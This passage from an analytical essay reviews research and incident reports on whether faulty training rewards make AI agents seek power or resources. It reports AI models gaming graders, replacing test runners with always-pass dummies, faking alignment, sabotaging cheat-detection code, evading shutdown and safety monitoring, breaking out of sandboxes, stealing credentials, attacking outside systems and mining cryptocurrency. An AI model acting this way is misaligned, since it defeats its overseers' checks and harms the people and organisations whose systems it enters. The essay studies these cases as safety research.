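The fine-tuned model talked of ruling people and the original didn't, so Δ is positive for stated wishes. But neither model had any resources available to take. A model that has learned to write like a villain will probably write that it wants power, whether or not it would act to get it.

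Harmless cheating can have a similar effect. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues wrote more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the measure used to grade it, on small tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 cheated on new kinds of task and favoured less knowledgeable graders. It also produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. A control model, fine-tuned on honest answers to the same requests, showed little of this. Some other models in the study learned to cheat without becoming otherwise hostile.

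Evading shutdown is closer to resource-seeking than an answer about ruling the world is, but the models were responding to a written scenario, not trying to keep a real system running. Neither study used a faulty reward. Both trained models to imitate examples of misconduct, without rewarding them for it.

### Cheating that training rewards

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat without examples, because any loophole the model finds earns reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and told it about several loopholes, either in its instructions or by adding invented articles to its training data. Then they trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that contained those loopholes. One loophole was to make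 a program quit early with the signal that normally means every test has passed.

The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour elsewhere got worse too. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had malicious plans. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of trials. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, so those runs provide a reasonable comparison with an uncorrupted objective.

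Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its misalignment on the other tests by 75 to 90 percent, even though it still cheated almost all the time. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be an assistant that breaks rules, while a model with permission learns only that this task allows shortcuts. If so, how much a faulty reward changes an agent's tendency to seek power depends partly on how the agent interprets its own cheating.

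Sabotaging the detector is more a way for the model to protect itself than to gain resources, since a weaker detector would help it keep cheating. The researchers didn't measure how much money or computing power the model would take if it had the chance.

### A partial reproduction

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, repeated the experiment with publicly available models and coding tasks (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). It trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. Some were told about the loopholes in their instructions and asked not to use them, while others learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 invented articles. The baseline models went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

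Many of the models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not when they had only the articles. Each model then took six tests of misalignment. The table shows some of the most misaligned runs, with their average over all six tests and their results on three of those tests.

| Model and source of its knowledge | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting monitoring | Questions from Betley and colleagues |
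|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-32B, instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% | 1.2% |
| Olmo-7B, articles, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo-7B, articles, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Olmo-32B, articles, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| Olmo-32B, articles, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

Much of the effect comes from a single test, framing a colleague, which contributes 65/6, or about 10.8, of the 12.8 points in the first Olmo-7B run. Olmo-7B showed very little hostility on the questions that had drawn so much from GPT-4o.

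The comparison with the baselines weakens the result further. Olmo-32B's average rose significantly above its baseline after the articles and reinforcement learning. Olmo-7B's rise was less clear because its baseline had also drifted towards misalignment, without any cheating. The articles raised the averages of Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any reinforcement learning, a rise that MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. Some of the misalignment may therefore have come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. When the team accidentally gave models both the articles and the instructions, three models became significantly more misaligned and GPT-OSS-120B significantly less so.

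Golechha and colleagues didn't find the protective effect that Anthropic had found from giving a model permission to cheat. They trained Olmo-7B with six versions of its instructions and saw the most framing and disruption under versions meant to prevent that behavior, though the differences weren't clear-cut. When they fine-tuned Olmo-32B on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o, its misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points.

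These tests provide little evidence about resource-seeking, because their misalignment scores combine power-seeking with malice, deceit and deliberate harm. The closest measure of protection is how often models disrupted monitoring, which ranged from 4 to 18 percent in the runs above. The true rates could be higher, because telling a cheating Olmo-32B that it was under evaluation reduced its misalignment more than telling it to behave well. That effect was small, and the team tested only two models for it.

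### Cheating without hostility

In 2026, other researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, two models that anyone can download, on varied coding tasks with many different loopholes. They gave the models no advance knowledge of these loopholes, but both learned to cheat by trial and error. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. Once, when it couldn't alter a set of tests, it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success.

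Both models also cheated more than their untrained versions on some new tasks. But they scored close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, both before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training. The researchers also tried to provoke hostility by adding an instruction that cheating was evil and forbidden. The cheating dipped, then recovered, and the models became no more misaligned in other ways.

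One of the new tasks came close to testing resource-seeking. The model had to speed up some calculations, and it could cheat by getting more processors than it was supposed to have. Cheating on this task rose steadily as the model trained on the other tasks. However, the model sometimes cheated by doing long calculations before the clock started, which needs no extra processors, so the overall cheating rate overstates how often it sought more computing power. An agent that can fake a fast result also has less need for extra processors.

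The models also didn't seem to pursue reward in general. In a maze task, they could have searched the computer's files for the scoring rule and exploited it. They rarely looked, though they did exploit the rule the few times they found it. The researchers concluded that training had mostly taught the models a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. An agent like that has little reason to gather resources in advance. But the researchers also warned that their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce anything stronger.

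### Why the results differ

The training method probably matters. Kimi and GPT-OSS models stayed friendly after reinforcement learning, but the same models became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. In fine-tuning, a model has to imitate text it might never have written, so the training can push it towards a different character. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own attempts and may find a way to cheat that fits the character it already has.

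Training on articles about cheating could also matter, because articles that treat reward hacking as a single, named vice may lead a model to associate it with other bad behaviour. That would explain why Anthropic's model, which was trained on such articles, changed a great deal, the Institute's models changed somewhat, and models not trained on them hardly changed. It can't be the full explanation, since Anthropic and the Institute also found misalignment in models that learned of the loopholes only from instructions. But instructions might create the same association, especially when they forbid the cheating.

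The loopholes also differed in variety. The Institute's tasks had three, and each worked every time. A model that uses the same few tricks on every task may come to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that needs a new trick each time may just become more resourceful. The researchers who trained Kimi and GPT-OSS proposed this explanation after seeing their results, so it needs a separate test.

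Models also differ in how easily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to teach cheating to Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless they were told to look for loopholes. Researchers using small models may therefore have to supply hints that change the result. Failed attempts are also less likely to be published, and some researchers say that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way failed.

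Cheating can also pass from one model to another. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with built-in flaws. In one, models reported whether their own answers were correct and were rarely audited. Models found the flaws without prompting, and fine-tuning a second model on a cheating model's answers made it cheat more. The underlying study, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, found that the tricks transferred to new tasks in "structured but limited ways", and that in several cases they lasted longer when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning. The games are evidence that this kind of cheating spreads, but they don't show whether it changes how strongly models seek resources, because none of them offered money or computing power to collect.

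### A model that broke in for a better score

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later test of what a large model would do after extensive training on faulty rewards. Researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments. Models had already cheated in some of them, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the rest. The researchers then put the model through simulated cybersecurity exercises. For comparison, they ran the same exercises on the model from before this training and on several publicly available models.

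The retrained model broke out of its simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' simulated systems to get an answer key. In one exercise, it was told that it was connected to the real internet and must not touch anything outside the exercise. It attacked an outside system anyway, after describing the system as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get past safety monitoring to cheat. The earlier version never carried out an unauthorised attack, and none of the public models misbehaved to the same degree.

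This is the most direct evidence that corrupted training can make a model take access it wasn't given. The model acted instead of only talking about power, and the comparison included an earlier version of itself. Δ was positive for access that would raise its score. However, another language model simulated the results of every action, so the retrained model might behave differently on real systems.

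The model's resource seeking also had clear limits. It appeared well behaved in tests without an obvious grader, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged their research, or sought reward beyond the current episode. This matches Mallen's description of an AI that seeks reward on the episode. The stolen credentials were resources for producing a high score. The model showed no sign of seeking resources for protection, although the exercises were short and a longer one might have given it a reason to seek them.

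The size of Δ is uncertain for two reasons. First, the retrained model had more reinforcement learning than its earlier self, so it may have become more persistent or better at breaking into systems, as well as more inclined to pursue high scores. Comparing it with a second copy given the same amount of training on sound tasks would separate these effects. The public models partly provide this comparison because they have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, but they have also had other safety training. Second, the public models' rewards were also somewhat faulty. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems that included loopholes and broken tasks. Comparing a badly corrupted model with slightly corrupted ones would tend to understate the effect of corruption.

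### Reinforcement learning against human feedback

Reinforcement learning might increase resource-seeking even when nothing is wrong with the reward, because it trains a model to get results. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested this with written tasks that let a model pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. It compared models trained mainly by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. The first group pursued instrumental goals roughly twice as often. In one case, a model told to make money set out to copy itself.

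The finding fits the idea that training for results makes models more willing to use any available means. But the two groups differed in developer and ability as well as training method. A model that is better at planning will think of more instrumental steps whatever its objective, so the difference in ability could explain some or all of the gap.

It also isn't clear which group has the corrupted objective. Human feedback is itself a proxy, since people may reward answers that merely sound good. A model trained on it may have learned to sound modest about power, which would lower its score in a written test without changing what it would do as an agent. The study is better evidence of how training methods affect stated plans than of how a corrupted objective affects the resources an agent takes.

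### Agents that took what nobody gave them

Some agents have taken computing power or access even when no experiment was testing for it. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, a language-model agent trained on Alibaba's cloud, used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In one case, it also opened a connection to an outside computer that could bypass the usual controls. Neither action was requested or needed for its tasks. The developers investigated after a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but when they matched the alerts to their logs, they found that the agent had started the activity itself.

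The developers describe these events as side effects of reinforcement learning. They may be right, but the case has no uncorrupted agent for comparison, such as the same agent working on the same tasks before reinforcement learning. We also can't determine from a record of commands whether the agent was pursuing money or repeating a pattern from code it was trained on.

In other cases, the extra access clearly served the assigned task. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour by Claude models, including bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to get round a tool's limits. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects on the outside world.

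More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises, where models try to retrieve a protected piece of data. In September, Anthropic assessed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, and when that failed it used a free email service. The company found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases. Claude Mythos 5 apparently sought money only as a means to complete the exercise, and only until it found a free alternative.

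In a separate set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (about 21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute had deliberately provided internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

Even a rate doesn't measure the effect of corruption. If a version of the model with a sound training history had done the same in 2 of 43 runs, corruption would have added about 16 percentage points. If the sound version had done it in 9 runs, corruption would have added nothing, and the behaviour would have come from the difficulty of the exercise or the model's ordinary persistence. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates that theft alone isn't evidence of a corrupted objective.

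Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of faulty rewards. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks changes to its training environments may explain why the later models show less biased reasoning, one of the faults behind the incident. But the models differ in other ways, and the company couldn't identify a single root cause.

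Incidents are also a biased sample of what corrupted agents do. A firewall raises an alarm when an agent mines cryptocurrency, but not when an agent with a corrupted objective sits idle or needs less computing power. Anthropic's search of about 481 million records looked for signs of internet access to find break-ins, so it would miss agents that had become inert. A collection of such cases will therefore contain far more agents that took too much than too little, whatever corruption does on average.
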